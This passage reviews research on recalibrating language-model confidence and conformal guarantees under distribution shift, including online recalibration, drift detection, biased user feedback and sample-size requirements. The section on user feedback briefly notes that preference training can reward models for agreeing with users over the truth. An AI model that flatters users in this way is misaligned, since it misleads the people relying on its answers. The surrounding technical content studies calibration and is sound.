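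Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves. In short biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. Removing a quarter of the claims raised this share by about 15 points on questions from Google searches, and removing only about a tenth gave a similar gain on maths problems. When they calibrated on random halves of the data, the average result matched the target closely. Results for individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is unsurprising with 25 calibration questions.

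### Separate guarantees for groups of prompts

The guarantee of conformal factuality is an average over prompts, so it can hold overall while failing on particular topics. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when they were about subjects that probably appear rarely in the model's training data. Someone who asked mostly about obscure people would therefore get less than the promised accuracy, even with the same model and filter.

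Their solution builds on a 2023 method by Gibbs and colleagues, which replaces the single threshold with a function g(x) of the prompt's features. They fit g by quantile regression, which minimises

(1 − α) · (amount by which the score exceeds g) + α · (amount by which it falls short of g)

averaged over the examples. With α = 0.1, a score above g costs nine times as much as one equally far below it, so the best constant g is the 90% quantile. The fit includes the new prompt with a trial value for its unknown score, for the same reason that split conformal prediction uses n + 1 instead of n. If the features indicate which groups a prompt belongs to, a slightly randomised version has exactly 1 − α coverage in every group, even if the groups overlap.

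More generally, for every weighted sum f of the features,

E[f(X) · (1{correct} − (1 − α))] = 0

where 1{correct} is 1 if the filtered answer has no false claims and 0 otherwise. As with multicalibration, the guarantee therefore transfers under covariate shift if the density ratio is such a weighted sum, so someone must choose features that can express the shift. Lin and colleagues consider this infeasible for prompts, because the ways in which texts can differ are too numerous to specify in advance.

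Cherian and colleagues also address the loss of true claims. On medical questions with a 90% target, the frequency score kept only 24% of the claims on average, while a learned combination of four scores kept 39%. They therefore also let the target vary between prompts, choosing a level for each that should keep at least 70% of the claims and reporting that level to the user. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it.

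The reported level serves as a confidence score for the filtered answer. In tests with 2,354 calibration questions, the levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed share of correct answers. The test questions came from the same medical benchmark as the calibration questions, so this result doesn't show that the levels would be accurate in another field.

### Nearest-neighbour weights for each token

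Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) apply conformal prediction during text generation, in a method they call non-exchangeable conformal language generation. The method builds a prediction set for each next token and weights the calibration examples by their similarity to the current context, so the nearest neighbours determine the threshold. Because the weights change with the text, the method does not require training a domain classifier for each new target.

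Lin and colleagues criticise the similarity measure as ad hoc and note that the method has no coverage guarantee. Barber and colleagues' bound doesn't provide one, because it requires weights that don't depend on the data. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that even guaranteed coverage for tokens would not guarantee correct answers. If each set contains the right token 90% of the time and the misses are independent, all 20 sets for a 20-token sentence contain the right token only 12% of the time. The model may also choose a wrong token from a set that contains the right one.

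### Conformal factuality when the answers change

Conformal factuality requires the labelled answers to resemble the new ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't, using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives a reference text along with the question.

Claims can be scored by a language model that rates each one, or by a much smaller entailment model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, that compares each claim with the reference. In biographies without a shift, using the entailment model to compare each claim with the whole reference worked at least as well as the language model's ratings and took less than a hundredth of the computation.

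For the main shift test, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote the answers and rated the claims. The threshold came from either 50 other questions answered by the same model or 50 annotated GPT-4 examples published by Mohri and Hashimoto. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on maths problems. Some entailment-based scores seemed robust to the shift, but they removed many more true claims. An empty answer counts as correct, so a filter can look robust because it removes too many claims.

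The scores that had seemed robust with Qwen3-4B behaved differently when Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M to both write the answers and rate the claims. The threshold depends on how highly the scoring model rates false claims. That can change with the model that rates the claims or with the model that writes the answers, since different models make different mistakes. The entailment models stayed the same, so their results probably changed because the answers did. The experiment can't separate the two causes for the language-model ratings.

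The GPT-4 examples differed from the new tests in more than the model. GPT-4 answered the factual questions without reference texts, and people labelled its claims. In the new tests, the models had reference texts, and another language model, GPT-5-nano, labelled the claims. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from the change in grading.

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of filtered answers without false claims fell sharply as they replaced more claims. Replacing 10% is a severe test, because an answer that had ten true claims then contains a false one, and the whole answer counts as wrong if a single false claim passes the filter.

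Another experiment replaced some of the calibration claims with false ones. When a quarter of the test claims were false replacements, replacing a tenth of the calibration claims left the results far below the target. Replacing more of them brought the results up to the target but left many more answers empty. The scores did not separate the false claims from true ones, so recalibration could only make the filter stricter.

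### Changing the model's settings

Coverage can also fail when the questions, correct answers and trained model stay the same but the way the model is run changes. Companies often quantise a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and they may change its temperature, which divides the token logits as in temperature scaling. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied how such changes affect coverage when they are made after calibration.

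In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8, the probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 gave the set {A, B}. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits give 0.78, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.01, and the set shrinks to {A}. At a temperature of 2, they give 0.40, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.12, and the set grows to {A, B, C}. The set changes even if no answer is sampled, because the temperature changes the probabilities.

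The audit covered eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It tested 12 configurations, combining three number formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with more answer options), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions), DBpedia (sorting texts into 14 topics) and MobileActions (choosing phone functions). The table shows average coverage over the eight models in the 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5, with a target of 90%.

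| Benchmark | Calibrated on same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst | All settings pooled | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90% | 64% | 51% | 69% | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 83% | 79% | 82% | 91% |
| DBpedia | 90% | 86% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| MobileActions | 90% | 90% | 88% | 90% | 91% |

Coverage varied more between individual models than the averages show. On DBpedia with the 4-bit format, the worst calibration setting gave one model 89% coverage and another 22%, averaged over the temperatures in use. Mismatched calibration sometimes raised coverage. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia, at the settings in the table, coverage averaged 95% with mismatched calibration and 91% with matched calibration.

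The model's accuracy probably explains much of whether coverage rises or falls, though Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts the direction. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the model's first choice. This lowers the nonconformity score of the correct answer when the first choice is right, and usually raises it when the first choice is wrong. If the model is right less than 90% of the time, the 90% threshold lies mostly among the scores from its mistakes, so a threshold fitted at a higher temperature is too low and coverage falls. If the model is right more than 90% of the time, the old threshold is too high and coverage rises. This fits the severe losses of coverage on MMLU-Pro, which is hard for small models, and the rise for Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia, where its accuracy was about 96%.

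Temperature seems to matter more than quantisation, but the averages don't separate their effects. Each average covers 11 mismatched calibrations, and in nine of them the temperature differed from the one in use, often together with the number format. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either change is enough to cause a mismatch, but showing this would require comparisons in which only one of them varies. They found the same general pattern with two other nonconformity scores.

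This kind of shift is much easier to repair than a change of subject because the old labels are still correct. Someone who knows the new settings can rerun the labelled questions with them and compute a new threshold, which restores coverage to about 90%. If the settings are unknown, one can calibrate separately for every plausible configuration and use the highest threshold. This guarantees at least 90% coverage for each configuration included, but not for any left out.

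This protection makes the sets larger. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have about 9.5 options on average, the sets contained an average of 7.1 options with matched calibration and 7.5 with the highest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried inferring the likely settings from the model's output probabilities and using the highest threshold among those. This method divides the permitted error between inferring the settings and covering the answer, and it raised the average to 8.6 options. For two of the eight models, the sets contained nearly every option.

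## Online recalibration from a stream of feedback

Each time feedback shows whether a deployed model's answer was right, online recalibration adjusts the confidence score or prediction set for the next question. The feedback might be whether code passes its tests or whether a customer accepts an answer or complains. Because this feedback comes from the target domain, online methods can follow any kind of drift, including conditional shift, which reweighting source inputs cannot correct. But they react only after errors have occurred, and their reliability depends on the quality of the feedback.

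### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction computes one threshold for a fixed miss rate α. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace α with a working level αₜ that changes after every answer:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set for question t missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The threshold for question t is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores, so a lower αₜ gives larger sets.

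With a target miss rate of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the level starts at 0.1 and the first 12 sets miss, it falls to −0.008. While the level is below zero, each set contains every possible answer and can't miss, so the level rises back to zero over the next eight questions.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T answers,

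number of misses − αT = (α₁ − α_T₊₁) / γ

The level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because a set containing every answer always hits and an empty set always misses. In the example, the number of misses can therefore exceed the target by at most 11 or fall below it by at most 91. After 1,000 answers there can be no more than 111 misses, whatever the questions were. Gibbs and Candès apply the looser limit in both directions, which puts the miss rate after T answers within 91/T of the target.

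This guarantee does not require exchangeability, overlap or density ratios. But it applies only to the average over the stream, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee for that reason. Suppose 400 easy questions in a row produce no misses, which raises the level from 0.1 to 0.5. The questions then become so much harder that a set contains the right answer only if the level is 0.05 or lower, and the next 50 sets all miss. The overall miss rate is 50/450, or 11%, which is close to the target, but anyone who started using the system after the change has seen only misses.

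Average coverage also doesn't measure whether the sets are useful. A method that outputs nine sets containing every possible answer and then one empty set would meet a 90% target exactly.

The method recovers faster with a larger step size, but the sets then swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès analyse a simplified version without random noise, in which the miss rate is a piecewise linear function of the level. Suppose 90% coverage in the new domain requires a level of 0.02 instead of 0.1. The miss rate starts at about 17%, and with a step of 0.01 its excess over the 10% target halves roughly every 75 answers. Halving the step doubles this time.

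They tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a 90% coverage target and a step size of 0.005, and report that it performed well on all 12 stocks they examined. They show results for four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than would be expected if each day had an independent 90% chance of being covered. However, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so a month of poor coverage would not be visible.

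### Online Platt scaling

The same idea works for probabilities. Platt scaling corrects a score s to q = σ(a · logit(s) + b), and a and b can change after each outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The simplest rule takes a small step that reduces the log loss on the latest answer:

a ← a − η · (q − y) · logit(s)

b ← b − η · (q − y)

The starting values a = 1 and b = 0 leave scores unchanged. With a step size η of 0.1, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 lowers a to 0.80 and b to −0.09, so the next score of 0.9 becomes 0.84. If the answer is right, the next score of 0.9 becomes 0.905.

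Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, use a more elaborate rule called the online Newton step, which also takes account of the earlier gradients. Its guarantee concerns regret, the total log loss of the online method minus that of the best single pair (a, b) chosen with hindsight. If all raw scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99, then for any sequence of at least ten answers

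regret ≤ 2(e^B + 10B) · ln T + 1

where B, which must be at least 1, limits the size of the pairs in the comparison (a² + b² ≤ B²). For B = 1, the bound after 10,000 answers is 235, or 0.024 per answer. Correcting the scores in the earlier example of 100 answers reduced log loss by 0.022, so the worst-case bound needs tens of thousands of answers before it can confirm a gain of that size. The method may do much better in practice.

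A method can have low regret and still fail to keep up with drift, because regret only compares its loss with that of the best single map. If answers with a score of 0.8 are right 90% of the time in the first half of a stream and 50% in the second, the best single map gives them 0.7, which is 20 percentage points off in both halves.

In simulations, online Platt scaling adapted to shifting data. Gupta and Ramdas trained a classifier on the first 1,000 points of a stream whose inputs gradually moved into a region absent from the training data. While the classifier was still accurate, the online map barely changed its probabilities. For a period after that, no Platt map could help much, and the method mostly lowered confidence. Once the classifier's predictions had become the opposite of the truth, the map reversed them by making its slope, *a*, negative. The method also adapted to conditional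 shift, where only the relation between input and label changed.

Calibeating adds a second correction. The system sorts the online scores into ten bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of earlier answers in the same bin. If earlier answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 were right 85% of the time, the next answer in that range gets 0.85. Gupta and Ramdas credit the name to Foster and Hart and much of the idea to a 2017 paper by Kuleshov and Ermon.

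No deterministic rule can stay calibrated on every possible sequence. If every answer with a score above 0.5 turns out wrong and every other answer turns out right, the scores are badly calibrated whichever ones the rule gives. Gupta and Ramdas therefore also give a version of their method that chooses randomly between bins, and they prove that calibeating can keep the scores calibrated even on adversarial sequences. This guarantee again applies to the stream as a whole. If a bin has 90% accuracy over 1,000 answers and then 50% over the next 100, its overall accuracy is still 86%.

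### Language models after a change of benchmark

*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) tested online recalibration in a system that asks several language models the same question and chooses between their answers. The method divides each model's stated confidence into three bands. In each band it keeps running averages of accuracy and stated confidence, giving each new outcome a weight of 4%, so the averages reflect roughly the last 25 outcomes. It then multiplies new scores by the ratio of average accuracy to average confidence. If recent accuracy is 0.6 and recent confidence is 0.9, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.6. When a band has few outcomes, the method relies more on the same model's ratio across all bands.

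The main comparison used nine models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and several from the Qwen family. Each method learned from one benchmark, kept its state when the questions switched to another, and received the outcome of every answer. Two of the switches went from simple Python exercises (HumanEval or MBPP) to the hard part of BigCodeBench, whose tasks need many software libraries. The third went from science and mathematics questions in MMLU to business questions in the harder MMLU-Pro. The table gives the ECE after each switch. The baseline figures are MARGIN's ECE plus the reported differences.

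| Method | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 66.8% | 66.8% | 18.7% |
| MARGIN | 13.0% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Online Platt scaling | 15.3% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Accuracy per bin, old outcomes fade | 28.1% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy per bin, last 200 outcomes | 41.1% | 37.9% | 7.2% |
| Confidence scaled by recent accuracy | 41.4% | 38.5% | 7.4% |
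| Recent accuracy as the score | 43.5% | 40.4% | 6.9% |

MARGIN beat all five baselines after both coding changes. After the change to MMLU-Pro, it beat four of them, and the comparison with the fifth, online Platt scaling, was inconclusive. The difference was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 points in MARGIN's favour to 0.4 against it. After a change from school mathematics to competition problems, MARGIN narrowly beat online Platt scaling, and the other four comparisons were inconclusive.

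Much of MARGIN's lead over the weaker baselines probably comes from discounting old outcomes faster. Three of those baselines average over a model's last 200 outcomes, but Armstrong used only 144 BigCodeBench tasks, so the averages still included results from the easier benchmark when the test ended. When he lowered MARGIN's weight for new outcomes to 0.5%, equivalent to a memory of about 200 outcomes, its ECE after the change from HumanEval rose from 13% to 47%. When the methods started on BigCodeBench with no history, online Platt scaling and the three 200-outcome methods beat MARGIN by 4 to 9 points. After the coding changes, MARGIN did as well with one band as with three, but using ten or twenty raised its ECE by 3 to 7 points.

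A short memory makes the corrected scores noisy, an effect these tests barely measure. An average over 25 outcomes has a standard error of about 8 percentage points when accuracy is 80%, so the scores fluctuate even when accuracy stays the same. The study also tested only abrupt changes, not gradual or recurring drift.

### The model's own check in place of outcomes

Some systems get no feedback on whether their answers were right. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) presents SECL, a method that replaces this feedback with P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. SECL trains the model to state a confidence closer to that probability.

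A change detector decides when to train. It follows the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. For each question it takes the entropy minus its running mean and a tolerance of 0.05, and adds the result to a total. The alarm goes off when this total has risen more than 3 above its lowest point. If entropy jumps by 0.35 and the running mean hardly moves, the total grows by 0.3 per question and the alarm comes after about ten questions. For each of the next 50 questions, SECL then does the following:

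1. Read the model's stated confidence c in its answer.
2. Ask the original model, without any of the updates, whether the answer is correct, and ask the same about several alternative answers. Comparing these probabilities gives a relative confidence c*. This corrects for the model's tendency to say "True" to whatever it sees.
3. Sort c and c* into ten bins. If they are in the same bin or in neighbouring ones, skip the question.
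4. Otherwise, train the model towards c + 0.5 · (c* − c), after limiting the difference c* − c to at most 0.15 in either direction.

If the model outputs a confidence of 0.9 and the check gives 0.3, the target is 0.9 − 0.5 · 0.15 = 0.825. Training changes only added weights, equal to 0.01–0.02% of the model's parameters, and these changes accumulate over the stream.

Hedna and colleagues used a stream of 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). They also ran the four sets in reverse order.

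| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, reverse order | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

ECE fell by 56–78% in the original order and by 16–60% in the reverse order. The ranking of answers got worse for three of the four models. SECL improved the Brier score for every model, to 0.241, 0.222, 0.254 and 0.251 in the order of the table. A constant score equal to each model's accuracy would have scored 0.244, 0.229, 0.250 and 0.223. That constant requires labels, but the comparison shows that the new scores do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

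SECL isn't entirely free of labels either. For each model, its self-check uses the temperature that gave the check its lowest ECE, and computing ECE requires knowing the correct answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the check's ECE ranged from 0.065 to 0.247 depending on the temperature.

The method also inherits errors from the signal it learns from. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-check with agreement among ten sampled answers, ECE rose to 0.432, far above the untrained model's 0.170. On Qwen 2.5 3B, where the self-check was no better calibrated than stated confidence, SECL brought no improvement. Afrin and Shihab's impossibility result also applies here, since nothing in the stream shows whether the self-check is still right in the new domain.

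### Drift detectors as triggers

SECL's alarm goes off only when entropy rises, so by itself it would miss a shift to questions that the model gets wrong with high confidence. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) compared several detectors on decision models, which output probabilities for a given list of options. Each simulated stream had 200 familiar items followed by 200 more, some or all of them from a shifted source. Every detector was set to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of streams without a shift.

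For Qwen3-0.6B, detectors that add up changes in the highest option probability, or in the distance between an input's hidden state and familiar ones, caught 97–98% of complete domain changes, usually within about a dozen items. Neither caught changes in how often each label was correct, because each input still looked familiar. A test that compares the frequencies of predicted labels with their usual values caught 95% of these, after about 37 items. The entropy of the option probabilities detected only 33% of domain changes. SECL uses token entropy, which is a different quantity, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to test SECL's detector separately.

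An alarm doesn't mean that the calibration map is wrong. After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, the same model had an ECE of 0.04–0.05 under the change in label frequencies, compared with 0.02 on familiar data and 0.10 on MMLU. The map can also become wrong without an alarm. A new grading rule can't trigger any of these detectors, because it leaves inputs and outputs unchanged.

Saeed and colleagues also tried switching to a stricter answering rule after an alarm, to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. On MMLU, the share of streams that exceeded this limit fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for Qwen3-4B. On a set of customer requests in which half fit none of the offered categories, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the small model. Their system can also retrain the model, but only with a labelled batch from the new domain.

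### How user feedback differs from labels

All three language-model studies replay benchmarks, with outcomes from software tests or answer keys. None uses feedback from users of a deployed system. Such feedback is often late, sparse, limited to the answer the user saw, and influenced by the user's preferences. Some of these problems weaken the guarantees more than others.

Delayed feedback is the mildest problem. If each outcome arrives 100 answers late, adaptive conformal inference can keep missing for 100 answers before the level adjusts. In the example with a step of 0.01, the largest possible excess over the target rises from 11 misses to about 101. The long-run miss rate still approaches 10%, but it could be as high as 20% after 1,000 answers. To recalibrate probabilities, the system also has to store each original score until its outcome arrives, as MARGIN does.

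Sparse feedback is harmless in the long run if the rated answers are a random sample, but they usually aren't. Suppose users rate half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones. Among answers with a confidence of 0.8 that are right 80% of the time, the rated ones are right only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10) = 44% of the time, so an online calibrator will lower 0.8 to 0.44. This is a label shift in correctness, so the odds formula can undo it, but only if both rating rates are known and don't vary with the score. With the same kind of feedback, adaptive conformal inference with a 10% target would bring the miss rate among rated sets to 10%, but the true miss rate would be about 2% and the sets would be much larger than necessary.

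When a user marks the displayed answer as wrong, the feedback doesn't show whether the prediction set contained the right one. Counting every such case as a miss, unless the set contains all the options, preserves the upper limit on misses. But if a model is right 60% of the time, three quarters of its sets would have to contain every option to keep the counted misses at 10%.

Feedback on the displayed answer is enough to recalibrate a single model's confidence, but not enough when a system chooses between models. Armstrong tested this by giving each method only the outcome for the model with the highest corrected confidence. After the changes to BigCodeBench, MARGIN's ECE was 30–34 points higher than with full feedback. Even if 144 tasks were split evenly, each of the nine models would get only 16 outcomes, and a model that the system seldom picks keeps its outdated correction. MARGIN still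 had a lower ECE than the five baselines, and the missing feedback hurt online Platt scaling even more.

Bias from users' preferences does the most damage because more feedback doesn't reduce it. Training on human preferences can reward agreement with the user over truth (Sharma et al., 2024, cited by Hedna et al.), and approval ratings could have the same bias. Suppose answers with a given score are right 60% of the time, and users approve all the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Their approval rate is 80%, so an online calibrator will settle on a confidence of 0.8 for these answers, however long it runs. Similarly, if users overlook half of the misses in prediction sets, adaptive conformal inference will hold the reported miss rate at 10% while the true rate is 20%. Both methods' guarantees still hold, but they apply to users' approval instead of correctness.

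Checking a random sample of answers against the truth avoids both selection and preference biases. Armstrong suggests regularly checking the answers that the system didn't choose, but hasn't tested this. Random checks are slow, though. If staff check 2% of all answers and only these update the level, collecting the 75 outcomes needed to halve an excess miss rate takes about 3,750 answers. Random checks can therefore follow slow drift, but after a sudden change, labeling a small batch of new questions at once is faster.

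## How much target data recalibration needs

Three kinds of data can help recalibrate a model for a new domain. Labelled source answers show how often the model is right on each kind of input. Unlabelled target inputs show how common each kind is in the new domain. Labelled target answers show how often the model is right in that domain, and only they can reveal a conditional shift. Source labels usually exist already and target prompts are easy to collect, but someone has to grade the target answers, so the practical question is how few graded answers are enough.

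### Source labels and the variance of the weights

The effective sample size of n reweighted source labels is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. Since the true weights average 1 over the source, their variance determines the loss:

ESS ≈ n / (1 + Var(w))

In the two-topic example, the variance of the weights is 4/3, so the average squared weight is 7/3. When the domains differ in several independent ways, the average squared weights for each difference multiply together. If a question has ten independent yes-or-no features, and each goes from 25% "yes" in the source to 75% in the target, the average squared weight is (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800, and 500 source labels contain almost no information about the target.

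Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give a lower threshold in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They show that, in a fairly general setting, about e^KL examples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source, which equals the average logarithm of the weight over target inputs. The threshold is 1.7 examples for one such feature and 243 for ten.

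*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that taking logarithms dampens the influence of rare, large weights. As a result, e^KL never exceeds 1 + Var(w) and can be far smaller. For example, if both domains are normal with the same mean and the target has three times the variance, e^KL is only 1.6 while the variance of the weights is infinite.

The larger number is safer for planning. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) bases the required sample size on the variance when the variance is finite and on e^KL when it isn't. Above the e^KL threshold, the error bound in *Beyond exponential tilting* shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples.

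These results all assume exact weights. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that estimating the weights adds error, and cites evidence that the correction can be fragile even when the shift seems minor.

### Unlabelled target inputs

In the two-topic example, a thousand target prompts are more than enough. Sorting them by topic gives topic A's share with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the estimated accuracy by about half a point. But this assumes that topic is already known to be the only relevant difference between the domains.

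Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, study the harder case in which the weights are unknown. They want to estimate the target average of an unknown function f, with values between −1 and 1, to within an error of ε, using labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. For example, if f is 1 for questions the model gets right and −1 for the rest, its average determines the model's accuracy. The table shows how many examples are enough under different assumptions, leaving out constant factors. The last row is an earlier result that they cite.

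| Assumption | Labelled source examples | Unlabelled target inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both domains normal and close together, d features | d²/ε² | d²/ε² |
| The same, with uncorrelated features of equal variance | d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Both in one exponential family with D parameters, weights from logistic regression | B⁴D/ε⁸ | B⁴D/ε⁸ |
| f smooth, with norm at most M, weights from kernel mean matching | (MB/ε)² | (M/ε)² |

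B measures how far apart the domains are, and in the last row it is the largest possible weight. With the 384-dimensional sentence vectors that Lin and colleagues used and an ε of 0.1 (5 percentage points of accuracy), the first row gives about 15 million examples and the second gives 38,400. In the logistic-regression row, halving the error multiplies the requirement by 256. These are all upper bounds, so the actual need could be much smaller. But no single number exists, because the same pair of domains can require a thousand prompts or millions depending on the assumptions.

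With n source labels, Liu and colleagues' method needs about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each domain to learn almost as fast as it would with known weights. The number ι, which is at least 1/2, measures how smoothly the relative density ratio varies with the input. For 500 labels, this gives 250,000 inputs at ι = 1/2 and about 11,000 at ι = 1, again ignoring constants. The result is for kernel regression, which estimates a whole function. A calibrator with one parameter should need fewer inputs, though nobody seems to have proved how many fewer.

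Under label shift, recalibration only has to estimate one frequency per class from the inputs. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) simulated such shifts for models that choose from a list of options. On FPB, a financial sentiment dataset, bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM reduced one model's ECE from 0.271 to 0.035. Most of the improvement came from correcting miscalibration that existed before the shift.

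More unlabelled data can't make up for a lack of overlap between the source and target distributions. Adil and Błasiok note that without any overlap, the task is impossible even for someone who knows both densities exactly.

### An experiment with 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab compared source labels, unlabelled inputs and target labels on the same transfers. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer 40 questions from each of eight domains, including arithmetic, exam questions, reading comprehension, summarization and code. Each grader received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer before stating its confidence.

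Eight domains make 56 ordered pairs of source and target, so the eight main graders, open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, give 448 transfers. Four newer graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. Repeating the main experiment with answers written by Llama-3.2-1B adds another 448, for a total of 1,176.

Each domain had 40 questions, split into a set of 24 and a set of 16. Source calibrators used the source domain's set of 24. In the target domain, the set of 16 provided labels for the target calibrators, and the set of 24 was the test set. The last column of the table covers the repeat, and the other columns cover the 448 main transfers. Each Brier score is the raw average plus the reported change.

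| Calibrator | Labels used for fitting | Brier score | Worse than raw scores | Worse than raw, Llama answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | – | – |
| Temperature | 24 source | 0.267 | 13% | 8% |
| Platt | 24 source | 0.362 | 34% | 24% |
| Weighted Platt | 24 source | 0.362 | 34% | 23% |
| Platt with label-shift correction | 24 source | 0.437 | 49% | 59% |
| Pooled temperature | 168 from seven domains | 0.251 | 17% | 9% |
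| Temperature | 16 target | 0.243 | 9% | 5% |
| Platt | 16 target | 0.278 | 12% | 11% |

Platt scaling and temperature scaling both did better when fitted on 16 target labels than on 24 source labels, and slightly better than when fitted on 168 labels from other domains. Platt scaling transferred worse than temperature scaling because its parameter b carries over the accuracy of the source domain. In a fifth of the source fits, the Platt slope fell below 0.01, so nearly every answer got the same confidence. If that confidence is 0.05 and the target accuracy is 60%, the Brier score is 0.54.

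A constant confidence of 0.5, which needs no labels, has a Brier score of exactly 0.25. The temperature fitted on target labels scored 0.243, and its ECE was still 0.254. Most of its Brier gain therefore came from removing the extreme confidence of small graders whose confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (mean AUROC 0.61). For these graders, the experiment is stronger evidence for drastically lowering confidence than for the value of 16 labels.

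The evidence for using target labels is stronger with the better graders. For the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw Brier score was 0.299. Platt scaling raised it by 0.018 when fitted on the source, with harm in 55% of transfers, and lowered it by 0.118 when fitted on 16 target labels. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the raw score was 0.232. Fitting on the source raised it by 0.052, while fitting on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.052 and did no harm in any target domain. In both cases the target labels brought the score to about 0.18, well below 0.25.

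The 448 transfers are also not all independent. A calibrator fitted on target labels is the same whatever the source, so there are only 64 combinations of grader and target. The 9% harm rate means harm in six of them, compared with 11 for the pooled temperature, and the 95% intervals (0–24% and 3–37%) overlap widely. Across ten random splits, the target temperature was always best or tied for best, and its harm rate never exceeded 16%. But the test sets are tiny, the questions are all in English, only one grader is a frontier model, and both models that wrote the answers are very small.

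Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the accuracy gap between two domains predicts how much Platt scaling helps or hurts. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 with the Llama answers. It would have been 0.44 if they had estimated the gap with labels that were also in the test set, an easy mistake when data is scarce. For both answer models, the raw Brier score on the 16 target labels predicted the error after recalibration more reliably. Estimating the gap also requires target labels, so it can't replace measuring the error directly.

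### Why the weights changed nothing

Weighted and unweighted Platt scaling had the same average Brier score on the real transfers. To rule out a faulty implementation, Afrin and Shihab simulated shifts of known types from their records. In the main control, answers with below-median scores were right 75% of the time and the others were right 25% of the time. Most source scores were high and most target scores were low, so weighting had to affect the results. The table gives target Brier scores, and its label-shift row uses EM as the estimated correction.

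| Shift | Unweighted Platt | Estimated correction | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, designed so that weights matter | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real transfers | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The implementation therefore works when its assumptions hold. On the real transfers, the word-count classifier had a median AUROC of 1.0 and gave nearly equal weights. The paper attributes this to a lack of overlap in the word-count representation.

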